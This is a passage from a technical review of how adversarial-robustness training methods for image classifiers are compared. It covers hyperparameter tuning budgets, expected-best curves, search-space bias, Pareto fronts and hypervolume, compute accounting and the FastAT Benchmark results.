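| 1 | 49.50% | 42.40% |
| 5 | 49.97% | 48.07% |
| 8 | 50.00% | 49.99% |
| 9 | 50.00% | 50.39% |
| 20 | 50.00% | 51.86% |

A has the higher expected score with up to eight trials, and B does from nine onwards. Both methods get the same budget in every row, so the winner depends on the size of that budget. A paper that compares them after five trials would reach the opposite conclusion from one that compares them after twenty, even though both experiments are properly matched.

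Dodge and colleagues found the same pattern in real sentence sentiment classifiers. They ran 50 random trials for each model. Logistic regression, a simple linear model, had higher expected accuracy than a convolutional network with a budget of up to about ten trials, and the convolutional network did better with more. In another comparison, they measured the budget in computing time. Keeping a pretrained language component fixed was best with between six hours and a day, while retraining it was best with ten days.

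A comparison with unequal tuning budgets can still be informative when the method with the smaller budget wins, because tuning that method more would not overturn the result. If the other method wins, its extra tuning may be the reason. Readers can apply this reasoning only if papers report their budgets. Of 50 language-processing papers from 2018 that Dodge and colleagues sampled, 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the ranges searched.

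To estimate the curve from *B* completed trials, Dodge and colleagues replace the unknown probabilities with the observed frequencies. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate is too low on average for any *n* above 1. It is equivalent to drawing *n* of the observed scores with replacement, so some draws repeat and the best score is more likely to be missed. Averaging the maximum over every set of *n* different trials removes the bias:

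$$\hat U_n=\sum_{j=n}^{B}\frac{\binom{j-1}{n-1}}{\binom{B}{n}}\,V_{(j)}$$

Here *V*₍ⱼ₎ is the *j*-th lowest score. The fraction is the share of sets in which that score is the highest, because the other *n* − 1 members must come from the *j* − 1 scores below it.

The bias can reverse a ranking. In simulations based on real tuning results for two document classifiers, Tang and colleagues found that with 25 completed trials, the original estimate ranked the wrong classifier first for every *n* from 20 to 25. With 50 completed trials, nominal 95% confidence intervals made by resampling the trials contained the true value only about 70% of the time by *n* = 20. Such a curve is therefore least reliable at its right-hand end, where *n* approaches the number of trials actually run.

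### How the search space favours a method

Two methods given the same number of trials are still tuned unequally if one has a better search space. Suppose good learning rates cover half of one power of ten. Each trial then has a 0.1 probability of finding one if the search covers five powers of ten, and a 0.25 probability if it covers two. With ten trials, the wide search finds at least one good rate 65% of the time, and the narrow search 94% of the time. Researchers tend to know where the good values lie for their own method, so they can give it the narrow range without intending to favour it. Dodge and colleagues point out that nobody can fully measure how much past experience has shaped the ranges for a popular method, and conclude that there may be no simple way to make a comparison fair.

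A search range can also leave out the good values. A search that stopped at a weight decay of 2 × 10⁻⁴ would have missed the 3.5 points that PGD-AT gained from the higher value. When the best value found is at the edge of the range, a better one may lie outside it, and the usual remedy is to extend the range until the score falls. Mao and colleagues did this for one parameter of SABR and STAPS (a combination of SABR and TAPS), raising it in steps of 0.1 until the results stopped improving consistently.

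An extra parameter spreads the search more thinly if the number of trials is fixed, but gives the method more trials if the search covers a full grid. Mao and colleagues describe their tuning budget as the same for all methods, but on MNIST at 0.3 the values they list for the penalty and *w* give 24 combinations for IBP. Including MTL-IBP's additional parameter raises this to 72, and including one of TAPS's parameters raises it to 144. They narrowed the searches by judgement, so these are grid sizes rather than counts of runs. Even if the extra parameter did nothing, we would expect the best of 72 equally good configurations to beat the best of 24 by about 0.4 standard deviations of the random variation between runs. That is trivial next to an eight-point lead but comparable to the differences on MNIST.

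Reusing a baseline's published settings causes a larger bias when the baseline is moved to a new dataset. Those settings were tuned on the old dataset, so the baseline gets no tuning trials on the new one. If the new method's developers have tried even a few configurations there, the tuning budgets are unequal.

### The tuning account for SORA

Teymourian and colleagues describe in unusual detail how they tuned SORA and its competitors. On new datasets, they started from the older methods' recommended settings and made what they call reasoned adjustments. They report spending at least as much search time on many of the older methods as on SORA.

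The SORA paper reports a search for SORA's settings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with limited experiments on PathMNIST, after which the settings were fixed. It describes the results on TissueMNIST, another medical dataset, and on ImageNet-100 and Tiny ImageNet as first runs. It also lists CIFAR-100 among the datasets with first-run results, although CIFAR-100 was used in the search, so it is unclear whether those results are first runs.

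The published searches allow a rough check on PathMNIST, where SORA's advantage is largest. The scores below are accuracies under a 10-step PGD attack. GradAlign and ELLE add penalties that keep the loss close to linear around each image, while ZeroGrad ignores the smallest gradient values.

| Method | Configurations listed | Fixed or recommended settings, three-seed mean | Best configuration listed |
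|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 5 | 0.78% | 8.65% |
| ZeroGrad | 5 | 5.69% | 16.42% |
| N-FGSM | 7 | 18.84% | 37.08% |
| AAER | 10 | 23.75% | 32.58% |
| ELLE | 6 | 40.52% | 44.21% |
| SORA | 27 | 43.56% | 46.85% |

SORA stays first when every method uses its best listed configuration, so unequal tuning does not explain its position. But its lead over N-FGSM shrinks from 24.7 points to 9.8. These PGD scores may also overstate the robustness of N-FGSM, which, with its recommended settings, fell to 1.90% under AutoAttack.

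SORA had far more configurations than any competitor, and the gap is even larger if we count only the useful ones. AAER's ten configurations all used the same value for its first parameter, and changing the second didn't affect the results, so the search effectively compared only four values of the third. One of them, 0.55, gave 32.58%, while at 0.75 the network assigned every image to the most common class. The search didn't test any values between 0.15 and 0.55, where a better one might be.

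SORA is also sensitive to its settings. Its 27 configurations range from 19.90% to 46.85% on PathMNIST. Teymourian and colleagues used that dataset to calibrate two of the three parameters, because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were too easy to reveal their effect. The configuration they chose is the second best of the 27 on PathMNIST, so the result on that dataset is weak evidence that SORA works on unfamiliar data.

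TissueMNIST is a better test because Teymourian and colleagues did no additional tuning on it for any method. N-FGSM's average accuracy under AutoAttack there is 0.4 to 1.8 points higher than SORA's on all four networks, while SORA has higher clean accuracy. N-FGSM's failure on PathMNIST therefore does not extend to every new dataset.

N-FGSM does better on PathMNIST with half the attack step, but that setting lowers its accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 from 48.73% to 39.84%. Whether to allow the setting on PathMNIST depends on whether the comparison is meant for people who can tune for each dataset. They can use it there without accepting the loss on CIFAR-10, but people who need one configuration for every dataset have to accept a loss on one of the two, and SORA is the better choice for them.

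Compute counts give some support to the argument that fast methods should need no tuning. A single-step method takes two gradient computations per update and ten-step PGD-AT takes eleven, so six tuning runs of the fast method use more computation than one PGD-AT run of the same length. On PathMNIST, that one PGD-AT run reached 50.70% under AutoAttack, compared with 35.54% for SORA.

### What the AlgoPerf rules add

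AlgoPerf, a benchmark for general training algorithms such as optimisers, handles the dispute by running two separate competitions. It does not test robustness, but its rules could be adapted to robust training. According to *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (2025), it measures how quickly an algorithm reaches a target score on fixed hardware, using several workloads that each have their own dataset, model and time limit. Every algorithm goes through five independent studies per workload and is scored on its median time, so one lucky run cannot decide the result.

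In the external-tuning competition, entrants submit a search space along with their algorithm. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) specifies that this space must be the same for every workload. Developers can still use what they know about their algorithm to choose the space, but they can't supply a narrow range around the best value for each dataset. A robust-training benchmark with this rule would require each method's developers to submit a single search space for all datasets, including CIFAR-10 and PathMNIST.

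The self-tuning competition allows no outside search. The original rules, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023), let an algorithm adjust its own settings during training but count the time spent doing so, so tuning has to save more time than it takes. These entries received three times the normal time limit to make up for the lack of outside tuning. The 2026 rules reduce this to 1.5 times and require a single fixed configuration for all nine workloads. SORA's claim to work everywhere without retuning should be tested in this kind of competition, with every rival also submitting one configuration chosen for all the datasets together, rather than values recommended for CIFAR-10.

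The AlgoPerf rules do not stop entrants from tuning privately on known workloads before they submit. For robust training, a dataset that the organisers reveal only after submission would prevent this.

A single study can also answer both questions with little extra compute if the shared recipe is the first trial in every method's search. The first trials then provide the shared-settings comparison, and the completed searches provide the tuned one. The difference between a method's two scores shows how much the shared recipe lowered its performance, and the expected-best curve shows how many trials the method needs to make up that difference. The curve must exclude the first trial because its formula assumes that every configuration is drawn at random.

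## Comparing whole trade-off curves instead of single results

The result of a tuned comparison also depends on which score the search maximises. Mao and colleagues tuned for certified accuracy. Tuning the same methods for clean accuracy, or for the sum of the two, could produce different settings and perhaps a different ranking.

### Why one pair of accuracies cannot rank methods

Most robust training methods have a setting that trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy. In TRADES this setting is β, and changing it from 1 to 5 shifts both accuracies by more than five percentage points. Zhang and colleagues found that values from 1 to 10 all worked well, so anyone who uses TRADES as a baseline can get quite different results depending on the value they choose.

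The limit on the training attack has a similar effect, and *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) uses it to adjust the trade-off in its own method. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* includes two runs of an earlier method, ReBAT, one with a larger limit of 10/255 in the later part of training. The larger limit raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.72% to 50.91%, which would rank that run higher in a table sorted by robust accuracy, but it lowered clean accuracy from 82.09% to 77.57%.

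Authors have the same freedom with a new method. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (2025) tests CKTAT, which transfers knowledge from an ordinarily trained network, at two values of its own weight β. At β = 0, two of the baselines are more robust than CKTAT. At β = 6, no baseline is, but PGD-AT has higher clean accuracy than CKTAT.

Two methods can also each do better on a different measure. *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training* (2023) proposes DBAT, which gives every class a second output for attacked images and merges the two outputs at test time. The table shows its CIFAR-10 results for WRN-34-10, with two ways of combining each pair of accuracies into one score.

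| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% | 69.0 | 65.3 |
| DBAT, default weight of 1 on attacked images | 95.01% | 40.08% | 67.5 | 56.4 |
| DBAT, weight of 8 | 92.56% | 45.91% | 69.2 | 61.4 |
| Generalist | 91.03% | 52.91% | 72.0 | 66.9 |

With its default weight, DBAT leads TRADES by 10 points in clean accuracy and trails it by 13 in robust accuracy. With a weight of 8, it beats TRADES on the mean but loses on the harmonic mean. The DBAT paper reports a third score, F1-robust, on which even the default version beats TRADES, by 0.710 to 0.659. Each formula fixes in advance how much clean accuracy a point of robust accuracy is worth, and users may value the two differently.

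### Dominance, fronts and hypervolume

One configuration dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. With clean accuracy *c* and robust accuracy *r*, configuration *a* dominates *b* when

$$c_a\ge c_b,\qquad r_a\ge r_b,\qquad (c_a,r_a)\neq(c_b,r_b)$$

A method's Pareto front is the set of its configurations that no other configuration dominates. The axes can be any two measures. Pan and Yao, for instance, plot robust accuracy against training time.

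Dominance ignores the size of a difference. In the table above, Generalist is 6.1 points higher than TRADES in clean accuracy but 0.17 points lower in robust accuracy, so it does not dominate TRADES. The 0.17-point gap could easily be due to chance, and few users would give up six points of clean accuracy to close it.

Suppose that two invented methods, A and B, each have two settings.

| Setting | Method A | Method B |
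|---|---|---|
| Favours clean accuracy | 90% clean, 40% robust | 88% clean, 45% robust |
| Favours robust accuracy | 82% clean, 51% robust | 80% clean, 50% robust |

A is the better choice for someone who needs at least 80% clean accuracy, with 51% robust accuracy against B's 50%, but B is better for someone who needs at least 85%, with 45% against A's 40%. A's lower setting dominates B's lower setting, but no setting dominates B's upper one, so the combined front has two points from A and one from B.

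Hypervolume turns a front into a single number. It is the area of the region that the front dominates, measured from a reference point. With the reference at zero and the *n* points sorted from the highest clean accuracy to the lowest,

$$\mathrm{HV}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-c_{i+1})\,r_i,\qquad c_{n+1}=0$$

The area is 0.08 × 0.40 + 0.82 × 0.51 = 0.450 for A and 0.436 for B. If only the area above 80% clean and 40% robust accuracy counts, B has the larger area, 0.0040 compared with 0.0022 for A. Because the choice of reference point can reverse the ranking, researchers should fix it before they see the results. They should also plot the fronts.

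### Comparing at matched clean accuracy

A simpler approach is to choose a level of clean accuracy and compare the robust accuracy that each method reaches there. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) gives enough results to do this. Its method, ARoW, is related to TRADES but penalises the most vulnerable images more heavily. On ResNet-18, TRADES scored 82.41% on clean images and 49.63% under AutoAttack. One ARoW setting has nearly the same clean accuracy (82.53%) and a robust accuracy of 51.33%, a gain of 1.7 points. Another has nearly the same robust accuracy (49.66%) and a clean accuracy of 85.30%, a gain of 2.9 points.

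Some of ARoW's advantage over TRADES may come from label smoothing, which ARoW used at a strength of 0.40. At a strength of 0.05 and a mid-range penalty weight, ARoW reached 83.54% standard accuracy and 49.88% robust accuracy. It still beat TRADES on both measures, but by only 0.25 points in robust accuracy.

Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023) argue in *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* that randomised smoothing methods should be compared at the same clean accuracy. Randomised smoothing is a certified defence that adds random noise to an image many times and predicts the most frequent answer. The certified radius is the distance from the image within which no change alters the prediction, and the average certified radius counts misclassified images as zero. Earlier papers compared methods at the same noise level, which they used for both training and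 testing. But a network can perform better when the two levels differ. For a network trained with noise of 1.00, lowering the test noise to 0.80 raised clean accuracy from 45.90% to 47.00% and the average radius from 0.492 to 0.531. Nandi and colleagues therefore propose adjusting both noise levels until every method reaches the same clean accuracy, and then comparing the radii.

Configurations rarely hit a target clean accuracy exactly, so a workable rule is to take each method's highest robust accuracy among the configurations that reach at least the target. Researchers can apply this rule at two or three targets chosen in advance.

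Every point on a curve also needs to be measured with a strong attack. Under PGD, DBAT scores 54.61% and TRADES 55.56%, so a plot based on PGD would show DBAT gaining ten points of clean accuracy while losing only one point of robustness. PGD's error can also vary along a single curve. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* that PGD is more likely to overstate the robustness of TRADES when β is low, which would make the high-clean-accuracy end of the curve look too good.

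### Four certified methods compared by their fronts

In 2019, *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness* proposed tuning adversarial training for several objectives at once. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos applied this idea to certified training in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. They compared IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP on the standard seven-layer network in each dataset setting.

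1. Train ten networks with random settings. Measure clean accuracy, and estimate certified accuracy with fast, incomplete verifiers, which fail to certify some safe images.
2. Fit statistical models that predict both accuracies for untried settings, together with the uncertainty of each prediction.
3. Train a network with the settings that have the largest expected gain in hypervolume, add the result to the data, and repeat until there have been 100 trials.
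4. Run the search three times with different seeds and merge the three fronts.
5. Test the merged front with a complete verifier, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. Where configurations have almost identical accuracies, test only one of them.

The search covered 12 settings for IBP, 13 for CROWN-IBP and 14 for each of the other two, and its ranges included the values from earlier papers. It targeted only networks above a minimum accuracy, which for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was 60% clean and 40% certified.

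The table lists the CTBENCH results of Mao and colleagues alongside the configuration that Kaulen and colleagues picked from each new front for comparison. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Dataset and limit | Method | CTBENCH | New front |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49%, 55.99% | 69.18%, 55.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.60%, 57.11% | 76.33%, 60.94% |
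| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 77.86%, 63.61% | 80.15%, 64.44% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82%, 64.41% | 79.87%, 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51%, 35.28% | 50.98%, 35.35% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 48.25%, 32.59% | 52.47%, 34.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 52.71%, 35.34% | 56.06%, 34.26% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28%, 35.41% | 54.18%, 35.27% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77%, 19.82% | 32.12%, 21.60% |
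| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | 28.44%, 22.14% | 30.82%, 22.20% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 30.58%, 20.96% | 42.10%, 27.42% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 35.97%, 27.73% | 39.75%, 30.67% |

The new configuration dominates the CTBENCH one in ten of the twelve rows, all except SABR and MTL-IBP at 8/255. Even CTBENCH's systematic search had therefore left several methods well short of their best, especially SABR on Tiny ImageNet. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the published settings in their own library, the scores were about the same or slightly lower, so the code does not explain the gains. For IBP and CROWN-IBP, an important change was to give the clean loss more weight during training than recent work had.

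At the larger limit, 8/255, the newer methods, SABR and MTL-IBP, bring little improvement over the older IBP and CROWN-IBP. All four contribute to the combined front, and IBP and CROWN-IBP supply the part with the highest clean accuracy. IBP's front reaches 62.20% clean accuracy (with 28.33% certified), while MTL-IBP's stops at 58.82%. MTL-IBP's best certified accuracy is 35.74%, slightly above IBP's 35.35%. Measured from zero with the fast verifiers, IBP has the largest hypervolume, at 0.213, compared with 0.207 for CROWN-IBP, 0.203 for MTL-IBP and 0.194 for SABR.

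Kaulen and colleagues describe SABR and MTL-IBP as complementary at the smaller limits, with SABR better for clean accuracy and MTL-IBP better for certified accuracy. The Tiny ImageNet results clearly support this. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, however, MTL-IBP's best certified accuracy is only 0.12 points above SABR's (64.61% against 64.49%), and they treat differences below 0.5 points as insignificant.

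That threshold comes from retraining the chosen configurations with three seeds, which gave standard deviations of up to 0.5 points. After averaging over the seeds, some configurations on the fronts dominated others. The search had trained each configuration only once, so chance could put a configuration on the front or keep it off.

The fast verifiers are another source of error. Across the configurations on a front, their ranking had an average correlation of 0.76 with the complete verifier's ranking, but only 0.33 for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The search may have discarded MTL-IBP networks that the complete verifier would have rated highly. (Correlations also tend to be low when the accuracies are close together, as they are on this front.)

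### Tuning on validation images instead of test images

The main fronts are too optimistic because Kaulen and colleagues chose configurations by their accuracy on the test set, which they describe as common practice. To measure the effect, they repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a random fifth of the training images set aside for validation, and verified the resulting fronts on the test set. The test-tuned front strictly dominated the validation-tuned one for every method at 2/255, and almost everywhere at 8/255.

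Part of the drop may instead come from a smaller training set. Setting aside 10,000 images leaves 40,000 for training, and the paper does not mention retraining the chosen configurations on all 50,000. The experiments used RWTH Aachen University's *CTRAIN* library, whose documentation gives an example of a search with a validation split. The example trains on the reduced set, loads the saved network that did best on the validation images and tests it without retraining it. If the experiment followed this workflow, the validation-tuned networks had a fifth fewer training images than the networks they were compared with.

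By a rough calculation, test-set tuning can explain a drop of at most about 1.4 points. An accuracy near 64% measured on 10,000 images has a standard error of 0.48 points. If errors are independent, the best of 300 equally good configurations would therefore look about 1.4 points better than it was. As with the choice of checkpoints, the inflation is greatest in this independent case. A larger drop would suggest that the missing training images mattered, and retraining the chosen configurations on all 50,000 images would separate the two effects. The comparison between the four methods is less affected, since each had the same number of trials on the same test images.

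*Mind the Gap* (Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues, 2022) points out that a configuration on the validation front may be dominated on the test set. Removing it at that stage would mean using the test set to select configurations, so the paper instead derives two fronts from the configurations chosen on validation data. The optimistic front keeps those that no other chosen configuration dominates on the test set, and the pessimistic front keeps those that dominate none of the others. One method is clearly ahead if its pessimistic hypervolume exceeds the other's optimistic one.

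They tried this on two credit-risk classifiers, measuring precision and recall. After 200 trials, a random forest beat a linear model because its pessimistic hypervolume (0.606) was higher than the linear model's optimistic one (0.599). After 500 trials, the forest's range had widened to 0.572–0.638 and overlapped the linear model's range of 0.564–0.592, so the comparison was undecided after the longer search.

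### What the fronts cost

The table adds up the hours that Kaulen and colleagues report for all four methods, with one H100 GPU per experiment.

| Dataset and limit | Search | Complete verification |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 877 hours | 3,883 hours |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1,253 hours | 1,605 hours |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 5,397 hours | 1,714 hours |

The total is about 14,700 hours, or 20 months on a single GPU. Shorter verification timeouts save much of this time and barely change the shape of the fronts. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, cutting the timeout from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced verification from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. This is a six- to sevenfold saving, although the paper describes it as more than tenfold. Tiny ImageNet needed 250 seconds per image, which roughly halved the verification time. Shorter timeouts lower the certified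 accuracies somewhat, so final scores still need the longer timeout.

Cutting the number of trials hurts the results more. Going from 50 to 100 trials per search raised hypervolume by 9% for SABR on Tiny ImageNet, but by only 1.5% for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

Varying a single setting produces a curve with much less compute. Kaulen and colleagues trained MTL-IBP with 20 values of the weight that balances its two losses and kept the published values for everything else. The 300-trial search produced a similar curve at 8/255 and a partly better one at 2/255. So 20 runs may be enough for a method that someone has already tuned well, but a new method, or an old one on a new dataset, has no tuned values to start from.

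Researchers can also reuse the existing fronts to compare a new method with these four. *Pareto-front models for Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* (2026) provides 145 of the trained networks for download.

### Users who need one operating point

If an application sets a minimum clean accuracy, someone deploying a classifier can tune and compare every method at that level alone, which takes less work than mapping whole trade-off curves. But the author of a method does not know each reader's minimum, and a small change in it can alter which method is best. On Tiny ImageNet, a user who needs 39% clean accuracy should choose MTL-IBP, which reaches 30.67% certified accuracy. If the minimum rises to 40%, the best choice becomes SABR, with 28.86%, because MTL-IBP's curve ends at 39.80% clean accuracy.

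Some methods let the user move along the trade-off curve after training. *A Fast and Efficient Conditional Learning for Tunable Trade-Off* (2022) notes that adversarial training with a fixed loss weight and attack strength produces one fixed balance, and proposes a network whose balance users can adjust. *MixedNUTS* (2024) mixes the outputs of a robust and a non-robust classifier, so users can change the mixture without further training, whereas TRADES needs a new network for every β. Comparing methods at a single operating point does not show this advantage.

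MixedNUTS also achieved a better curve than TRADES, but that comparison is less even because MixedNUTS uses two networks for each prediction. A larger TRADES network, added to offset this, did no better than the original, and the paper suggests that the old training schedule did not suit the larger size. The TRADES curve therefore shows the effect of varying β under one training recipe, and it may fall short of the best curve a full search would find.

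### Several threat models at once

Users may also care about more than one kind of attack. Wang and colleagues describe a trade-off in which training against changes limited separately for each colour value often reduces robustness to changes limited by their total Euclidean length, and vice versa. The definition of dominance extends directly to three or more measures.

One method is less likely to dominate another as more measures are added. If two methods differed at random on *k* unrelated measures, one would dominate the other with probability 2<sup>1−*k*</sup>, which is a half for two measures, a quarter for three and a sixteenth for five. With many threat models, most methods are on the front, so users have to say which attacks matter to them.

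A method can still improve some measures without worsening others. Nandi and colleagues certified one CIFAR-10 network twice, with Gaussian and with uniform noise, and combined the certificates. The combined classifier keeps the larger radius for each type of change when both versions predict the same class, and abstains when they disagree. Compared with Gaussian noise alone, clean accuracy rose from 59.30% to 60.26%, and the average radius for changes limited by the sum of their absolute values rose from 0.742 to 0.783. The average Euclidean radius stayed at 0.742. The combination dominates the original on these three measures, but it requires a second round of certification.

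Averaging robust accuracies across threat models can mislead. If a network withstands one attack on 50% of images and another on 60%, the average is 55%, but the share of images on which it withstands both is between 10% and 50%. Finding that share requires checking each image against both attacks. When attackers will never act together, separate curves are more useful. Zimmer and Karame treat transfer attacks and query attacks this way.

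The size of the permitted change can vary as well. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) plots robust accuracy against the attacker's limit for several kinds of limit. Its attacks look for the smallest successful change to each image, so robust accuracy at any limit is the share of images whose smallest successful change is larger than that limit. Its "defense frontier" is the highest robust accuracy that any tested model reaches at each limit. For certified accuracy, the average certified radius equals the area under the corresponding curve, so two methods with the same average can rank differently at small and large limits.

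## Measuring and matching the training budget

Every point on a trade-off curve comes from a training run, and a method whose runs use more computation may do better for that reason alone. Researchers often try to rule this out by training every method for the same number of epochs. That fixes how many images each run trains on, but one method may use five times as much computation per image as another.

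### What one training step costs

A forward pass computes the network's output for a batch of images, and a backward pass computes gradients. Each attack step needs one forward and one backward pass, as does the weight update, so training with a *K*-step attack takes *K* + 1 of each per batch. Teymourian and colleagues list the counts for the methods they tested.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
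|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 1 |
| FGSM, N-FGSM, SORA | 2 | 2 |
| GradAlign | 3 | 2 |
| NuAT | 4 | 2 |
| FreeAT with *m* replays | *m* | *m* |
| PGD-AT, 2 steps | 3 | 3 |
| PGD-AT, 10 steps | 11 | 11 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 12 | 11 |

Over the same number of epochs, ten-step PGD-AT makes 5.5 times as many passes as FGSM training. FreeAT processes each batch *m* times, so one of its epochs takes *m* times as much computation and includes *m* times as many weight updates as an ordinary epoch. Researchers therefore usually run FreeAT for fewer epochs.

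Passes also differ in cost. A layer with weights *W* turns its input *x* into *Wx*, which takes one matrix multiplication. The backward pass needs one multiplication for the gradient with respect to the input and another for the gradient with respect to the weights. An attack step needs only the input gradient. If a forward pass takes *F* floating-point operations (FLOPs, the individual additions and multiplications), an attack step costs about 2*F* and a weight update about 3*F*:

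$$C_{\text{PGD-AT}}=(2K+3)\,F\qquad\qquad C_{\text{ordinary}}=3F$$

If the code skips the weight gradients during the attack, ten-step PGD-AT takes 23*F* of compute, 7.7 times as much as ordinary training and 4.6 times as much as single-step training.

TRADES needs a further correction. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) counts 27*F* for a ten-step update, nine times the compute of ordinary training. The attack steps take 20*F*, and computing the clean prediction that the attack tries to move away from takes *F*. Computing the loss on both the clean and the altered images takes 2*F*, and the final backward pass takes 4*F* because it covers both sets. By this count, TRADES takes 17% more compute than PGD-AT. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues,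 2023) puts the difference at 8% with ten attack steps and 30% with one, so the correction matters most for single-step versions of TRADES.

Epochs can take different amounts of compute even within one run. *Ignition Phase* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the first adversarial epochs with ordinary ones without changing the total, and reports savings of 8% to 25%. With a *K*-step attack, replacing a share *s* of the epochs saves *sK*/(*K* + 1) of the passes, so a 25% saving with ten steps means that about 27% of the epochs are ordinary. At that saving, a baseline with the same number of epochs gets a third more compute than the new method.

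### Passes, FLOPs, time and memory

Counting passes needs no special equipment and gives the same result on any hardware, but it only works for methods that share a backbone. Counting FLOPs allows comparisons between backbones. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, a forward pass takes 10.5 billion operations in WideResNet-28-10 and 77.6 billion in WideResNet-70-16. GPU time is closer to what users pay for, but it depends on the hardware and the quality of the code. Peak memory determines whether a given GPU can run the method.

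These measures can give very different results. GradAlign's penalty depends on loss gradients, so its weight update has to differentiate through a gradient, which a simple count of passes doesn't capture. By that count, GradAlign needs 25% more passes than FGSM training. When Pan and Yao timed both methods on CIFAR-10 for their FastAT Benchmark, GradAlign took 5,612 seconds and FGSM training took 1,996. On Tiny ImageNet, GradAlign took 35,944 seconds, longer than PGD-AT, which took 28,575.

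FGSM-PGI also adds little work per step but uses much more memory, because it starts each attack from information saved for every training image in earlier epochs. Saving one perturbation for each of Tiny ImageNet's 100,000 images takes about 4.9 GB in 32-bit numbers. Pan and Yao measured peak memory on this dataset at 18.57 GB for FGSM-PGI and 4.56 GB for FGSM. Teymourian and colleagues could not run ATAS, whose memory use also grows with the dataset, on Tiny ImageNet with their RTX 4090 GPU.

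Timings also vary for reasons unrelated to the method. LIET took 2,605 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 2,344 on CIFAR-100, while FGSM with a random start took 1,902 and 2,066. The two datasets have the same number of images, all the same size, and the networks differ only in their last layer. A time difference below about 10% in the benchmark is therefore weak evidence that one method is faster. Teymourian and colleagues timed only the core training loop, repeated each run, kept other processes off the machine and checked that the GPU had not slowed down from overheating.

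### The FastAT Benchmark

Pan and Yao published the FastAT Benchmark in April 2026 to compare methods that aim to match the robustness of PGD-AT with less computation. They rewrote 19 of these methods in one codebase and added PGD-AT with and without weight averaging. The backbone is ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and PreActResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet. Training lasts 100 epochs with batches of 128 images, a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and a learning rate that rises to a peak and then falls. Each result is the mean of three seeds.

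The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack for ten of the 21 entries, with time and memory on CIFAR-10. The epochs column, calculated from the timings, shows how many epochs each method could complete in the 2,605 seconds that LIET needs for 100.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Time | Memory | Epochs in 2,605 s | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT with weight averaging | 50.49% | 7,027 s | 1.39 GB | 37 | 26.90% | 19.77% |
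| NuAT | 50.10% | 2,937 s | 1.90 GB | 89 | 14.41% | 10.20% |
| LIET | 49.99% | 2,605 s | 1.40 GB | 100 | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 2,647 s | 2.54 GB | 98 | 26.29% | 19.55% |
| FGSM-UAP | 49.44% | 2,552 s | 1.40 GB | 102 | 25.84% | 18.90% |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64% | 1,824 s | 1.95 GB | 143 | 26.20% | 18.74% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 5,612 s | 2.01 GB | 46 | 25.37% | 17.87% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 1,941 s | 1.39 GB | 134 | 24.86% | 18.79% |
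| PGD-AT | 44.33% | 6,954 s | 1.30 GB | 37 | 21.44% | 17.04% |
| FGSM | 37.28% | 1,996 s | 1.39 GB | 131 | 16.62% | 14.87% |

LIET, which removes label information during training to prevent collapse, comes within half a point of PGD-AT with weight averaging on CIFAR-10 in 37% of the time. This comparison is useful to someone who plans to train for 100 epochs, but it does not show which method is better at equal compute, because the benchmark fixes the number of epochs and only reports the time. In the 7,027 seconds that PGD-AT takes, LIET could train for about 270 epochs. Robust overfitting might make the extra epochs useless or harmful, and PGD-AT might lose little if it stopped after 37 epochs with a shortened learning-rate schedule. The published table is not enough to determine either effect.

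Pan and Yao plot the Pareto front of robust accuracy against time. On Tiny ImageNet, six methods are on the front, including plain FGSM and FGSM with a random start. These two are on it only because they were slightly faster than N-FGSM, finishing in 8,109 and 8,129 seconds compared with 8,163. N-FGSM is 3.9 points more robust than plain FGSM and took only 0.7% longer, a difference far smaller than the variation between the two CIFAR datasets.

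They also conclude that the methods rank in broadly the same order on all three datasets. NuAT is a large exception, as it is the best fast method on CIFAR-10 but the worst of all the entries on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

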